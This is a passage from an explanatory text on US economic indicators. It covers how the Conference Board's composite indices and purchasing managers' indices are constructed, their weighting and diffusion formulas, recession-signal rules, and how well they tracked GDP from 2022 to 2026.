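The contributions add up to 0.10 percent. Suppose the trend constant is 0.05, so the index grows by 0.15 percent. If its level last month was 120, the new level is 120 × (200 + 0.15) / (200 − 0.15) = 120.18. If the average level during 2016 was 96, rescaling changes last month's 120 to 125.0 and this month's 120.18 to 125.2, which is the published figure.

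Hours had a larger effect than permits, even though hours fell by only half a percent and permits rose by 4 percent, because the fall in hours was a full standard deviation and the rise in permits was only 0.8 of one. A plain average of the three figures would have been 1.34, nearly all of it due to permits.

The spread narrowed from 0.60 to 0.52 and still raised the index, because the level was above zero. Conversely, when short-term rates are above long-term ones, the spread lowers the index every month, even if the gap is closing. The Conference Board adopted this treatment in 2005 because it better reflected how the spread predicts turning points. Since 2012, it has also used levels for the new orders survey and the credit index. If these three components stay weak, they can therefore lower the index month after month, even if they don't weaken further.

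### What the weights mean

A smoother series gets a larger standardisation factor, regardless of its share of GDP or its forecasting record. In 2001, the factor was 0.1899 for weekly hours and 0.0184 for building permits, so a 1 percent rise in hours counted for about as much as a 10 percent rise in permits. In the coincident index, payroll employment had a factor of 0.479, compared with 0.109 for manufacturing and trade sales, mainly because employment changes so little from month to month.

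The Department of Commerce used to give extra weight to components with a good record over past cycles, but it stopped in 1989. Simple weights cannot be overfitted to past recessions, but there is no reason to expect them to be the best weights for forecasting GDP. A regression of GDP growth on the same ten components would almost certainly produce different weights.

Averaging also discards information. In the invented index, a month in which hours fall and permits rise can produce the same total as a month in which neither changes. A forecaster who follows only the published total has less information than one who follows all ten series and, by the argument in the previous section, will usually forecast less precisely if the weights are known. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the ten weights from a handful of recessions, and errors in those estimates may reduce precision more than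 the extra information improves it.

### What each index is for

The leading index is supposed to signal turning points. The Conference Board puts its lead at about seven months, but the lead has varied widely. For the version adopted in 1996, the handbook gives leads of 3 to 15 months at the six peaks from 1960 to 1990, averaging about 9, and leads of 2 to 8 months at the six troughs, averaging about 4. Forecasters cannot use all of this lead because, as the Conference Board warns, it usually takes more than six months, and sometimes years, to establish that the index has passed a peak.

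The leading index takes its average growth from the coincident index, through the trend constant, and the size of its swings depends on its components and their factors. A 1 percent rise in the leading index over six months therefore does not imply that GDP will rise by 1 percent, or by any other particular amount. Forecasting GDP growth from the index requires a separate estimate of the relation between the two, and that relation may shift.

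The coincident index approximates current output month by month. Its turning points have stayed within three months of the official ones since 1960. This is partly to be expected, because the NBER's committee dates recessions using output, income, employment and trade, which are much the same measures the index combines. The index also covers some parts of the economy only indirectly. Its industrial production series leaves out services, and its sales series counts some goods several times on their way from factory to shop.

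The lagging index helps to confirm turns in the other two. If it falls some months after the leading and coincident indices do, their declines were probably more than noise. Its timing is the least regular of the three. It turned 3 to 22 months after the troughs between 1961 and 1991, and it peaked a year before the recession that began in July 1990.

### The recession signal

The leading index falls for a month or two several times a year without a recession following, so economists traditionally treat only three consecutive monthly declines as a warning. The handbook lists thirteen such runs outside recessions between 1959 and 1999. Four, in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995, were not followed by a recession within a year, and two others began only in the month when the economy peaked. Requiring four consecutive declines removed two of the false alarms but also several correct warnings.

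The Conference Board prefers to look at what it calls the three Ds: the duration of a decline, its depth, and its diffusion, meaning how many components share in it. Its current rule signals a recession when two conditions hold together over six months:

- the diffusion index of the components is at or below 50, and
- the leading index has fallen at an annual rate of more than 4.3 percent.

For the first condition, the Conference Board's *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes* gives a component 1 point if it rises by more than 0.05 percent, 0 if it falls by more than 0.05 percent, and half a point otherwise. The diffusion index is the average score times 100. If four components rise, one is flat and five fall, the index is 45 and the condition holds. The second condition amounts to a fall of about 2.2 percent in six months. A crash in share prices alone might meet the second condition but would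 not meet the first.

The threshold applies only to this index. In 2001 it was −3.5 percent, which according to the handbook was equivalent to about −2 percent on the index before that year's revision. The revision removed a step that had scaled the leading index's swings down to those of the coincident index, so the same economic weakness produced a larger fall in the leading index.

The 2001 version of the rule signalled all six recessions between 1959 and 2000, on average five and a half months ahead. In 1981 and 1990, however, both conditions were met only as the recession began. The rule gave one clear false signal, in 1966, and borderline ones in 1989 and 1995. The Conference Board defends some false signals by noting that growth slowed afterwards, which is fair if users want to know about risks but makes the rule harder to prove wrong. It also points out that it did not tune the rule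 to maximise its performance, but its economists chose the rule after seeing these recessions, and six is a small sample. The rule gave another false signal in 2022.

### Changing the list

If a leading index misses a recession, its makers can replace some of the components, and they have done so repeatedly. The economist Philip Klein, who reviewed the lists from 1938 to 1996 for the handbook, argues that nearly all the changes reflect better statistics, such as monthly figures in place of quarterly ones. Building permits, for example, replaced contracts for new floor space because permits come earlier in the same process. Four of the ten activities on the 1996 list were already on the 1938 list. Klein thinks the sequence of events in a business cycle has changed very little and that economists have only become better at measuring it.

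Later changes fit this account less well. The Conference Board revised the index in 2012, after the recession of 2007–09, and attributed the revision to structural changes in the American economy. It replaced the inflation-adjusted money supply with the new credit index from 1990 onwards but kept the money supply for earlier years, so the published history combines two different lists of components. The Conference Board expected the new version to predict turning points more accurately, citing its performance since 1990 and especially around 2008. But it had chosen the components after seeing the 2007–09 recession, so only later recessions can test them.

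The choice of components can change the apparent lead considerably. The index peaked 18 months before the 1990 recession with the components chosen in 1989, but only 6 months before it with those chosen in 1996. No forecaster in 1990 could have used the 1996 list, so the revised index's better-looking record is little evidence of what people could have foreseen at the time.

### Two other designs

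The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes leading indicators for its larger members and several other economies. These are meant to anticipate turns in output relative to its long-run trend, typically six to nine months ahead, whereas the American leading index is meant to anticipate recessions, in which output falls. For most countries, the OECD has used GDP as the measure of output since 2012, and used industrial production before that.

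OECD statisticians first use a statistical filter to remove the trend from GDP and each component. The filter takes out movements that last longer than ten years and those shorter than one year, which are mostly noise. They then standardise the components, average them with equal weights, and scale the result so that its swings match those of detrended GDP. A reading of 100 corresponds to the trend. The OECD's indicator for the United States has similar components to the Conference Board's, including share prices, weekly hours, orders, housing starts and an interest-rate spread, and it also has no measure of consumer prices.

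Suppose GDP is 1 percent above trend, and the trend grows by 2 percent a year. If GDP grows by 1 percent over the next year, it returns to trend. Output has risen throughout, but the OECD's target, GDP as a percentage of trend, has fallen from about 101 to 100. A good indicator should have turned down in advance, but that downturn wouldn't be a forecast of recession. The method also depends on knowing the trend, which is hardest to estimate for the most recent months because later data aren't available yet.

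James Stock and Mark Watson took a different approach in 1989, in work for the NBER. They wanted an index with an explicit statistical meaning, so they began with a model of the coincident index. It assumes that one unobserved variable, c, accounts for the movements that four monthly series have in common:

change in series = constant + weight × (change in c) + movement specific to that series

Stock and Watson's four series were industrial production, personal income less transfers, manufacturing and trade sales, and hours worked by employees. The first three are also in the official coincident index, which uses the number of employees instead of hours. Stock and Watson estimated the weights from the data, together with the path of c that best accounted for the common movement, and used that path as their coincident index.

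They then defined the leading index as a forecast of it:

leading index = expected growth of c over the next six months

To make this forecast, Stock and Watson used past values of c and seven other series: building permits, unfilled orders for durable goods, the exchange rate of the dollar, the number of people working part-time because of slack demand, the ten-year Treasury yield, and two interest-rate spreads. One spread was between ten-year and one-year Treasury yields. The other was between Treasury bills and commercial paper, which companies issue to borrow for short periods. This second spread tends to widen when investors worry about companies' ability to repay. The list included neither share prices nor consumer prices. Stock and Watson also used the model to calculate the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later.

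A reading of 2 percent on their leading index thus meant that the model predicted 2 percent growth in the coincident index, and anyone could calculate the error six months later. The weights were also the ones that had best predicted growth in the past, whereas the Conference Board's depend only on volatility. The drawback is that estimated weights reflect past relations between the series and growth. If an interest-rate spread had widened before earlier recessions, the model could miss a recession that began without a wider spread.

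## How survey diffusion indices and PMIs are built

Most components of the composite indices are measured quantities, such as hours worked and building permits, and collecting them takes weeks. Asking companies whether business has gone up or down is quicker. The American leading index includes one survey measure, the new orders index from the Institute for Supply Management (ISM).

ISM, an American association of purchasing managers (the people who buy materials and services for companies), surveys manufacturers every month. S&P Global, a financial data company, runs similar surveys in more than 40 countries, including the United States. Each publishes a headline purchasing managers' index (PMI) for manufacturing. In November 2026, ISM's index for the United States was 55.4 (Smith, 2026, *November ISM Report*) and S&P Global's was 53.8 (信報財經新聞 [*Hong Kong Economic Journal*], 2026). The two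 surveys differ in whom they ask and how they combine the answers.

### From answers to an index

The questionnaires are simple. For production, new orders, employment and several other items, respondents say whether this month was higher than, the same as or lower than last month. They don't give amounts. The survey organisation then turns the answers to each question into a diffusion index:

diffusion index = percentage answering "higher" + ½ × percentage answering "same"

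ISM's *Manufacturing PMI® at 52.7%* (2026), the report for March, gives the percentages behind each index. Of the respondents, 24.6 percent had a larger backlog of unfilled orders than in February, 59.6 percent had the same and 15.8 percent had a smaller one. The index is the "higher" share plus half the "same" share, so it was 24.6 + 29.8 = 54.4. This equals 50 plus half the 8.8-point gap between "higher" and "lower". The Conference Board uses the same formula to count rising components, with data series in place of firms.

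Some indices need a seasonal adjustment because orders and production rise and fall at the same times every year. The raw answers on new orders in March 2026 give an index of 57.25, but ISM published 53.5 after adjustment. ISM forecasts its seasonal factors for the year ahead, whereas S&P Global re-estimates its own every month using the latest data.

The index reading that matches no change in the official statistics can differ from 50. ISM's comparisons with government data show that official production tends to grow only when the production index is above 52. For inventories, the threshold is 44.5. Managers' answers therefore seem to lean slightly towards "higher" for production and more strongly towards "lower" for inventories.

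### From five indices to one

The headline manufacturing PMI is a weighted average of five diffusion indices. ISM gives them equal weights, but S&P Global does not.

| Sub-index | ISM weight (%) | S&P Global weight (%) | ISM reading, February 2026 | ISM reading, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New orders | 20 | 30 | 55.8 | 53.5 |
| Production | 20 | 25 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Employment | 20 | 20 | 48.8 | 48.7 |
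| Supplier deliveries | 20 | 15 | 55.1 | 58.9 |
| Inventories | 20 | 10 | 48.8 | 47.1 |

The five March readings add up to 263.3, and dividing by five gives 52.7, the published PMI. With S&P Global's weights, the same readings would give 53.1. The choice of weights made little difference that month, but it matters more when the five indices are far apart.

S&P Global uses weights that Theodore Torda of the US Department of Commerce chose to make the index anticipate changes in GDP more accurately. He chose them for ISM's survey, but ISM has since dropped them. The components that tend to move first, above all new orders, get the most weight, according to IHS Markit, which ran S&P Global's surveys before S&P Global took it over.

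Neither organisation standardises the five indices as the Conference Board does with its components, so the most volatile ones affect the headline more than their weights suggest. Both surveys also ask about prices, but the answers are not included in the PMI and are more useful for forecasting inflation.

S&P Global also surveys service companies. Its composite PMI averages the manufacturing and services results, weighted by each sector's share of GDP.

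### When late deliveries raise the PMI

ISM's supplier deliveries index rises when deliveries get slower. In March 2026, 19.5 percent of respondents reported slower deliveries and 1.7 percent reported faster ones, which gave an index of 58.9. S&P Global's version falls when deliveries slow, but the company inverts it before calculating the PMI, so slower deliveries raise both headline PMIs.

The PMI formula counts longer delivery times as a sign of growth because suppliers normally fall behind when demand is strong. But deliveries also slow when a war blocks shipping or an epidemic closes a supplier's factory. The formula counts these delays as growth too, even though they restrict production. IHS Markit described one such period, when supply delays stopped manufacturers from raising output as fast as their orders were growing.

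In March 2026, for example, ISM's PMI rose from 52.4 to 52.7 only because the deliveries index rose 3.8 points, which added about 0.8 to the PMI. The other four indices together fell by 2.5 points, which by itself would have lowered the PMI by 0.5. Respondents mentioned the war with Iran for the first time, and a food manufacturer blamed the unrest for container delays and longer lead times. Of the comments ISM received, 64 percent were negative. A forecaster who saw only the headline PMI would have concluded that manufacturing growth had picked up slightly.

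The deliveries index was still high in August, at 59.3, according to the economic data company Haver Analytics. Haver interprets the high levels of 2026 as a sign that firms were having trouble getting supplies.

The distortion was much larger in April 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy. As first published, ISM's indices were 27.1 for new orders, 27.5 for production, 27.5 for employment, 49.7 for inventories and 76.0 for supplier deliveries, and the PMI was 41.5. If the deliveries index had been 50, the PMI would have been about 36. S&P Global's weights would have given about 37 with the same deliveries index, since they put less weight on deliveries and more on orders and production. The PMI was still low enough for ISM to classify April 2020 as a month of contraction for the whole economy, the only one in that recession.

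A forecaster can avoid the problem by using the new orders or production index directly. But leaving deliveries out altogether loses the information about demand that they contain in ordinary times.

### A regional survey on another scale

Several regional banks in the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, run their own surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has published results since May 1968. According to Advisor Perspectives, a financial news site, the Philadelphia survey's panel has about 250 manufacturers in eastern Pennsylvania, southern New Jersey and Delaware.

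The user guide to the Philadelphia Fed's *Manufacturing Business Outlook Survey* defines its diffusion index as the percentage reporting an increase minus the percentage reporting a decrease. The index ranges from −100 to 100, and zero means equal shares reported increases and decreases. Halving the index and adding 50 converts it to the PMI scale, so a Philadelphia reading of 10 corresponds to a PMI of 55, and a 10-point move in the Philadelphia index corresponds to a 5-point move in a PMI.

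The headline number comes from a single question about general business activity, not from an average of answers about orders, production and other items. Slower deliveries therefore can't raise it automatically, but respondents have to decide for themselves what "business activity" covers. The bank also asks firms what they expect in the coming months and publishes those answers as separate indices.

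### How many firms, not how much

A diffusion index measures how widespread a rise is but does not directly measure its size. A factory that produced 1 percent more than last month and a factory that doubled its output both count as "higher".

The Philadelphia Fed illustrates this with its employment index for September 2024, which was 10.7. In that month, 10.7 percent of firms had added workers, none had cut any, and 89.3 percent reported no change. The index would also have been 10.7 if 50.7 percent of firms had added workers and 40 percent had cut them, even though about 91 percent of firms would then have changed the size of their workforce instead of about 11 percent.

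Economists nevertheless tend to read a higher PMI as faster growth. A method that John Carlson and Michael Parkin proposed in 1975, for survey answers about expected inflation, shows when this is justified. Applied to output, it rests on two assumptions:

- Growth differs from firm to firm and follows a normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s.
- Firms ignore small changes. They answer "higher" if output grew by more than d percent, "lower" if it fell by more than d percent, and "same" otherwise.

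Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The shares of firms giving each answer are then:

share "higher" = Φ((m − d)/s)

share "lower" = Φ((−m − d)/s)

The remaining firms answer "same". The index is 50 plus half the gap between the two shares in percentage points. Since 1 − Φ(−x) = Φ(x), this simplifies to:

index = 50 × [Φ((m − d)/s) + Φ((m + d)/s)]

The table gives some results for d = 0.5.

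| Average growth, m (%) | Spread, s | "Higher" (%) | "Same" (%) | "Lower" (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40.1 | 19.7 | 40.1 | 50 |
| 1 | 2 | 59.9 | 17.5 | 22.7 | 69 |
| 3 | 2 | 89.4 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 93 |
| 6 | 2 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 55.0 | 9.6 | 35.4 | 60 |

Raising average growth from 0 to 1 percent raises the index by 19 points, but raising it from 3 to 6 percent adds only 7, because nearly all firms are already growing and faster growth hardly changes their answers. The same happens in a slump, where average growth of −3 percent gives an index of 7 and −6 percent gives 0.2. Near 50 the relation is close to a straight line, so a linear regression of output growth on a PMI can work well in ordinary times but badly when growth is very high or very low.

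In the last row, average growth is 1 percent, as in the second row, but the index is 9 points lower because firms' results are more spread out. A forecaster who saw the index drop from 69 to 60 would naturally conclude that growth had slowed. In a contraction, a wider spread raises the index. If average growth is −1 percent, doubling s from 2 to 4 raises the index from 31 to 40 without any improvement in output.

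The separate percentages help here, because two shares are enough to solve for two unknowns. If a is the value for which Φ(a) equals the share answering "higher", and b is the corresponding value for "lower", then:

m = −d × (a − b)/(a + b)

s = −2d/(a + b)

The Philadelphia Fed's *Manufacturing Business Outlook Survey* (2025) reports that 13.4 percent of firms increased employment in December 2025 and 0.4 percent reduced it, for an index of 12.9. From these shares, the formula estimates average employment growth at 0.41 times d, where d is the largest change that firms ignore. In the bank's hypothetical case, 50.7 percent of firms add jobs and 40 percent cut them, which gives a lower index of 10.7 but average growth of 1.15 times d. If d is the same in both cases, average growth is nearly three times as high in the hypothetical case.

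The survey answers alone do not determine d, so a researcher has to estimate it by comparing them with official figures. The normal distribution is also only an approximation, and it cannot reproduce the answers of September 2024, when no firm reported a cut. Even so, the calculation shows that the index discards information contained in the percentages. ISM and the Philadelphia Fed publish both, so a forecaster who uses only the index is ignoring available information.

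### Breadth and size in practice

The most extreme case on record came in the spring of 2020, when the United Kingdom's composite PMI fell from 53.0 in February to 36.0 in March and 13.8 in April. *Quantifying the economic response to COVID-19 mitigations and death rates via forecasting* (Nason and Wei, 2021) describes these as falls of six and eight standard deviations. British GDP shrank by a record 20 percent in the second quarter.

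The index clearly showed that output was falling, but not by how much. Under the Carlson and Parkin assumptions, with d = 0.5 and the ordinary spread of 2 used above, an index of 13.8 implies that output fell by a little over 2 percent on average. If the spread was 20, because some firms had closed completely while others kept operating, the same index implies a fall of about 22 percent. A forecaster who had estimated the link between the PMI and output in calmer years would have predicted far too small a fall. The PMI also had little room left to fall, because it cannot go below zero.

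Firms also compare each month only with the one before. A restaurant that closed in late March and stayed closed through May should have answered "lower" in April and "same" in May. If every firm had done the same, the index would have returned to 50 in May with output still at its lowest point. Similarly, a reading above 50 after a collapse means more firms are growing than shrinking, but output may still be far below its earlier level.

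The American leading index is a milder example that allows a direct comparison of breadth and size. In the six months to June 2026, seven of its ten components rose, so the diffusion index of the components was at least 70. Yet the composite index fell by 0.3 percent, because negative contributions from a few components outweighed the positive contributions from the rest.

### Who is missing from the panel

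A PMI can only reflect the firms that answer the survey. A manufacturing PMI leaves out the rest of the economy, including services, which account for more of GDP than manufacturing in most developed countries. The Philadelphia Fed gives the example of a sharp fall in energy prices. Makers of oil equipment lose orders, perhaps enough to push the bank's general activity index below zero, while consumers have more money to spend on other things.

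When households switched their spending back from goods to services after the pandemic, the bank's indices for activity, new orders and backlogs dropped to levels typical of a recession. The employment and shipments indices stayed positive for another year because, according to the bank, manufacturers had so many unfilled orders.

Surveys of service companies cover some of what manufacturing surveys leave out. S&P Global's manufacturing and services surveys normally exclude farming, mining, utilities, construction, retailing and public administration, although some countries have separate surveys of construction or retailing. *S&P Global PMI and ISM survey comparisons* (S&P Global, 2025) estimates that the company's American surveys cover about 70 percent of the economy. ISM's second survey covers everything outside manufacturing, including government, so its two surveys together cover the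 whole economy in principle.

S&P Global considers the exclusion of government from its PMIs an advantage for judging how companies are doing, because public services respond less to the business cycle and sometimes move against it. But the exclusion is a drawback for predicting GDP, which includes what governments produce.

A survey can cover an industry and still get too few answers from it. ISM surveys purchasing and supply executives, a post that small firms and banks often lack. S&P Global also accepts answers from chief executives, finance directors and owners. In 2022 its American services index fell below ISM's. S&P Global attributes the gap to a downturn in financial services, which appeared in its own survey and the official GDP data but not in ISM's survey. It suspects ISM had too few respondents in finance.

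S&P Global, a competitor of ISM, describes ISM's survey differently from ISM on two points. S&P Global understands that ISM has not asked companies to exclude their foreign operations, and suggests this as a reason for ISM's unusually strong readings in 2017–18. ISM says in its 2026 report that respondents cover only their American operations. S&P Global also describes the survey answers as unweighted, whereas ISM says it weights them by each industry's contribution to GDP.

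S&P Global weights survey answers by company size, but ISM does not mention doing so. Suppose an industry has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. Each small firm hires one person, and the large firm dismisses 50. Nine of the ten firms report a rise, so the unweighted employment index is 90, although the industry has lost 41 of its 1,000 jobs. Weighting the answers by employment gives an index of 9. This correctly indicates a fall but exaggerates the loss of about 4 percent, because the index still uses only the direction of each firm's change, not its size.

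The number of respondents also affects how much an index moves by chance. Haver Analytics reports that ISM's manufacturing figures are based on over 400 responses. If these were an equally weighted random sample, an index with a mix of answers like that for production in March 2026 would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The PMI's rise of 0.3 points that month could easily be due to chance. S&P Global receives responses from more than 1,300 American companies across its manufacturing and services surveys, and it finds that its production index fluctuates less from month to month than ISM's.

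Firms that have shut down do not return the questionnaire, and new firms cannot answer until the survey organisation recruits them. Suppose 5 of 100 equal-sized firms close and the other 95 produce as much as before. Output falls by 5 percent, but all 95 firms answer "same", so the index is 50. In a recession, when many firms close, the survivors' answers can therefore make the fall in output look smaller than it is. In a strong recovery, the panel can miss the output of newly opened firms.

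## How well these indices have tracked GDP

To turn a PMI or a leading index into a GDP forecast, forecasters have to estimate from past data how much growth has usually accompanied each reading and assume that the relation still holds. Economists have estimated this relation many times for PMIs. The Conference Board's leading index, which is meant to signal recessions, had its hardest recent test between 2022 and 2026.

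### From a PMI reading to a growth rate

The simplest method is to regress quarterly GDP growth on the quarter's average PMI. Koenig (2002), in *Using the Purchasing Managers' Index to Assess the Economy's Strength*, did this for ISM's manufacturing PMI. For the period from late 1983 to early 2002, the result was:

GDP growth = 0.27 × (PMI − 39.58) + 0.06 × (change in PMI since last quarter)

Growth here is an annual rate, and the second term is too small to distinguish from zero. ISM's PMI was 55.4 in November 2026. If it averaged 55.4 for a whole quarter, unchanged from the quarter before, the equation would give growth of 0.27 × 15.82, or 4.3 percent. The equation gives zero growth at a PMI of about 40, so at a reading of 45, GDP is probably still growing even though factories are probably cutting output.

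For GDP, Koenig uses a weighted average of five monthly readings instead of a plain average of three. GDP growth compares average output in one quarter with average output in the quarter before. A rise in January lifts output in all three months of the first quarter, while a rise in March lifts only the last. A rise in December also adds to first-quarter growth, because it lifts output throughout the first quarter but in only one month of the fourth. The weights from November to March are therefore 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If the five readings are 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, the weighted average is 50, compared with a plain average of 51 for January to March.

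The table gives Koenig's equations for manufacturing output and for GDP. R² is the share of the variation in growth that the equation accounts for, and the standard error is the typical size of its errors in percentage points.

| Growth in | Period | Effect of one point on the PMI | Extra effect in the first quarter | PMI at zero growth | R² | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output | 1948–2002 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 47.8 | 0.65 | 5.7 |
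| Manufacturing output | 1983–2002 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 46.6 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| GDP | 1948–2002 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 40.9 | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| GDP | 1983–2002 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 39.6 | 0.33 | 1.9 |

The PMI tracks manufacturing more closely than GDP, as one would expect from a survey of manufacturers. For GDP since 1983, it leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained. The standard error fell from 3.0 to 1.9, mainly because the economy had become steadier. Koenig's figures imply that quarterly growth had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points in the later period. Predicting average growth every quarter would therefore have given a typical error of about 2.3 points, and using the PMI reduced that by less than a fifth. The 4.3 percent forecast above has a 95 percent range of roughly 0.6 to 7.9 percent. That range is a little too narrow, because Koenig measured the errors on the same data used to fit the equation.

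The extra effect of a change in the PMI nearly disappeared after 1983. Koenig suggests two reasons. Firms may have begun to control their inventories more tightly, so that a sudden rise in output no longer ran down stocks and thereby held back the inventories component of the PMI. ISM had also enlarged its panel, which used to contain too many big, slow-moving companies. A forecaster who kept using the equation fitted to the whole post-war period would have overreacted to changes in the index.

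### The reading that means zero growth

Koenig's estimate of the PMI reading at which GDP growth is zero has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 45. The PMI is rarely that low, so the estimate comes mostly from extending a line fitted to higher readings. At the time, ISM said that a PMI above 42.7 indicated GDP growth.

ISM re-estimates this threshold every so often, and it lowered the figure from 48.7 in its report for December 2023 to 42.5 in its report for January 2024. The old threshold implied that the American economy had shrunk in every month of 2023 except September, while the new one implied that it had grown without interruption since May 2020. Official data support the new threshold, since GDP rose in all four quarters of 2023. The survey answers were practically the same in both reports, so the mistake came from the line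 ISM had fitted, not from missing information. The pandemic may have been responsible, because a few quarters with enormous swings in GDP can greatly change the slope of a regression line.

ISM (2019) equated the August 2019 PMI of 49.1 with GDP growth of 1.8 percent. With a threshold of 48.7 for GDP growth, the same reading would have suggested that the economy was barely growing.

ISM's services index for the same month corresponded to growth of 2.7 percent. ISM proposed combining the two indices into a "speedometer" for GDP, weighting manufacturing by its 12 percent share of the economy and services by the rest. Weighting the two growth estimates this way gives 2.6 percent. These weights are hard to justify, though, because the manufacturing index's 1.8 percent was already an estimate for the whole economy, not just manufacturing. Regressing GDP growth on both indices together would be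 better, since manufacturing may be more informative about the business cycle than its share of output suggests. Robert Dye, then chief economist at Comerica Bank, made the more careful claim in the same article that the economy could keep expanding with a manufacturing index of about 45, as long as other sectors were healthy.

PMIs can also overstate growth. In the second half of 2017, ISM's manufacturing index averaged about 59, which implies growth of about 5 percent under Koenig's equation. Williamson (2018) recalls in *Successful use of 'soft data' in nowcast models will depend on choice* that models using such surveys often predicted 4 percent or more for that half-year, while full-year growth was 2.3 percent. The comparison exaggerates the miss because the full-year figure includes a weaker first half. Williamson also worked for the company that produced the rival PMI, which had been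 lower. Still, a forecaster who relied on ISM's survey would have overestimated growth in 2017 and underestimated it in 2023.

Predicting only the direction of change is a less demanding test of the PMI. Tsuchiya (2012), in *Is the Purchasing Managers' Index useful for assessing the economy's strength?*, finds the index useful for predicting whether industrial production will rise or fall.

### When in the quarter a PMI helps

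ISM publishes its manufacturing PMI on the first working day of the following month. The official employment report usually comes out within the same week, industrial production about two weeks later, and the first GDP estimate a month after the quarter ends. The PMI is hardly ever revised, apart from small changes in the seasonal adjustment. But Koenig points out that, because the PMI comes out so early, the answers reflect what executives knew in the first half of the month, so the survey misses a shock in the second half.

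Koenig tested whether the PMI still improves GDP forecasts once official figures begin to arrive. The regressions cover 1980 to early 2002 and use only the data forecasters had at the time. One regression predicts GDP growth from data available a week after the quarter ends: employment, retail sales, industrial production and the last two PMI readings. It has an R² of 0.76 and a standard error of 1.5. Each of the three official series improves the forecast considerably.

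With those series included, the level of the PMI no longer affects the growth estimate, but its latest change does. If the index rises by 1 point between February and March, the estimate of first-quarter growth goes up by about 0.26 points. This makes sense because the official figures for March are still missing or provisional at that stage, and the PMI is one of the few signs of how the quarter ended. Two weeks later, with a complete set of sales and production data, the effect is slightly smaller, at 0.21 points, and the R² barely changes.

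Koenig also tried the new orders and production indices separately, and neither did as well as the headline PMI. New orders did not systematically lead production, even though ISM gave orders the most weight at that time, as S&P Global still does.

Surveys add less to a model that already includes many other series. *Nowcasting US GDP* (Lahiri and Monokroussos, 2013) added ISM's indices to a large data set in which, as in real life, some series were more up to date than others. The indices improved estimates of the current quarter's growth at the beginning of the month, before other monthly data came out. The newer survey of service industries also became increasingly useful. So in the first month of a quarter, when almost no other data on that quarter are available, a PMI may be the best evidence. By the time statisticians publish GDP, a forecaster who relies on the PMI alone is ignoring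 better data that have come out since.

### The American record from 2022 to 2026

The Conference Board's leading index started to fall in early 2022, and both GDP and the index's record gave some reason to take the decline seriously. GDP had fallen in the first quarter and, according to the first estimates, in the second, though statisticians later revised the second-quarter figure to a small rise. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Index of Leading Indicators Fell Again in July* reported that the index had fallen 1.6 percent in six months and called it a very accurate guide to recessions over the past 60 years.

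By December 2022, the Conference Board was forecasting a recession. Ozyildirim (2022), in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, expected it to begin around the end of 2022 or early in 2023. The leading index kept falling, and for most of 2023 it was about 8 percent lower than a year earlier, according to The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November*. Yet all four components of the coincident index rose in November 2023, including employment and industrial production.

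The Conference Board's next monthly report, *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024), still predicted that GDP would shrink in the second and third quarters of 2024. GDP grew at an annual rate of roughly 3 percent in both.

The table compares the leading index with the coincident index and GDP over three six-month periods. The index changes for 2023 come from The Conference Board, and those for 2025 from The Conference Board (2025). Each GDP figure is the rounded average of the official annual rates for the two quarters that best match the period.

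| Period | Leading index, change over six months (%) | Coincident index, change over six months (%) | GDP, annual rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to June 2023 | −4.3 | 0.8 | about 2.5 |
| June to December 2023 | −2.9 | 1.1 | about 4 |
| February to August 2025 | −2.8 | 0.6 | about 4 |

The coincident index correctly showed that the economy was growing, as it is meant to, but even it rose more slowly than GDP. Doubling its six-month changes gives annual rates of about 1.6, 2.2 and 1.2 percent. The most likely reason for the gap is that employment has by far the largest standardisation factor in the index, and output per worker was rising. A forecaster who used these rates as estimates of GDP growth would have been too low each time, by nearly 3 percentage points in 2025.

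The Conference Board withdrew its recession signal in February 2024, although the decline in its leading index had not shrunk. The index had fallen by 3.0 percent over the six months to January, or nearly 6 percent at an annual rate, well past the 4.4 percent threshold then in use. But the rule also required the decline to be widespread, and it no longer was widespread enough, because six of the ten components had contributed positively over those six months, the first time in two years that so many had. The Conference Board (2024) now expected growth to slow to nearly zero in the second and third quarters, which was closer than the previous month's forecast but still about 3 points too low.

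The Conference Board (2025) reported that the figures for July 2025 had triggered the recession signal again, as did those for August, when the diffusion index was only 25. GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 0.5 percent in the first quarter, largely because companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect, but was estimated at the time to have grown at a rate of 3.3 percent in the second. Contrary to its own rule, The Conference Board (2025) did not forecast a recession. It correctly expected the expansion to continue in the near term despite headwinds. The Conference Board later noted that the signal had not reappeared in the figures through December 2025.

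The index took almost another year to recover. The Conference Board (2026) put the six-month decline at 1.3 percent in November 2025 and 0.3 percent in May 2026. Six-month growth turned positive in July 2026, at 0.2 percent, for the first time in more than four years. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance directors, listed better credit conditions, higher share prices and more new orders among the causes. The Conference Board (2026) also credited fewer unemployment insurance claims and more building permits.

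The recovery was weak. The index fell 0.1 percent in August, according to The Conference Board (2026), and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Unchanged In September* (2026) reported no change in September. Yet GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 4 percent that quarter.

Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) gives some evidence on whether GDP itself is mismeasured. Gross domestic output, which averages GDP with a separate measure based on incomes, grew at almost the same rate as GDP in the third quarter, so the strength does not come only from how statisticians measure spending. However, new data lowered industrial production by about 1.4 percentage points relative to January 2025, employment remained much weaker than GDP, and retail sales and consumption had been flat for two months. Some of the weakness in the monthly indicators was therefore real,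 even though total output grew rapidly.

### Factories and the yield curve

Another well-known warning accompanied the fall in the leading index. ISM's manufacturing PMI was below 50 for 26 months in a row, from November 2022 to December 2024, according to the seasonally adjusted figures available when that run ended. It then rose slightly above 50 for two months before falling below 50 again for the rest of 2025.

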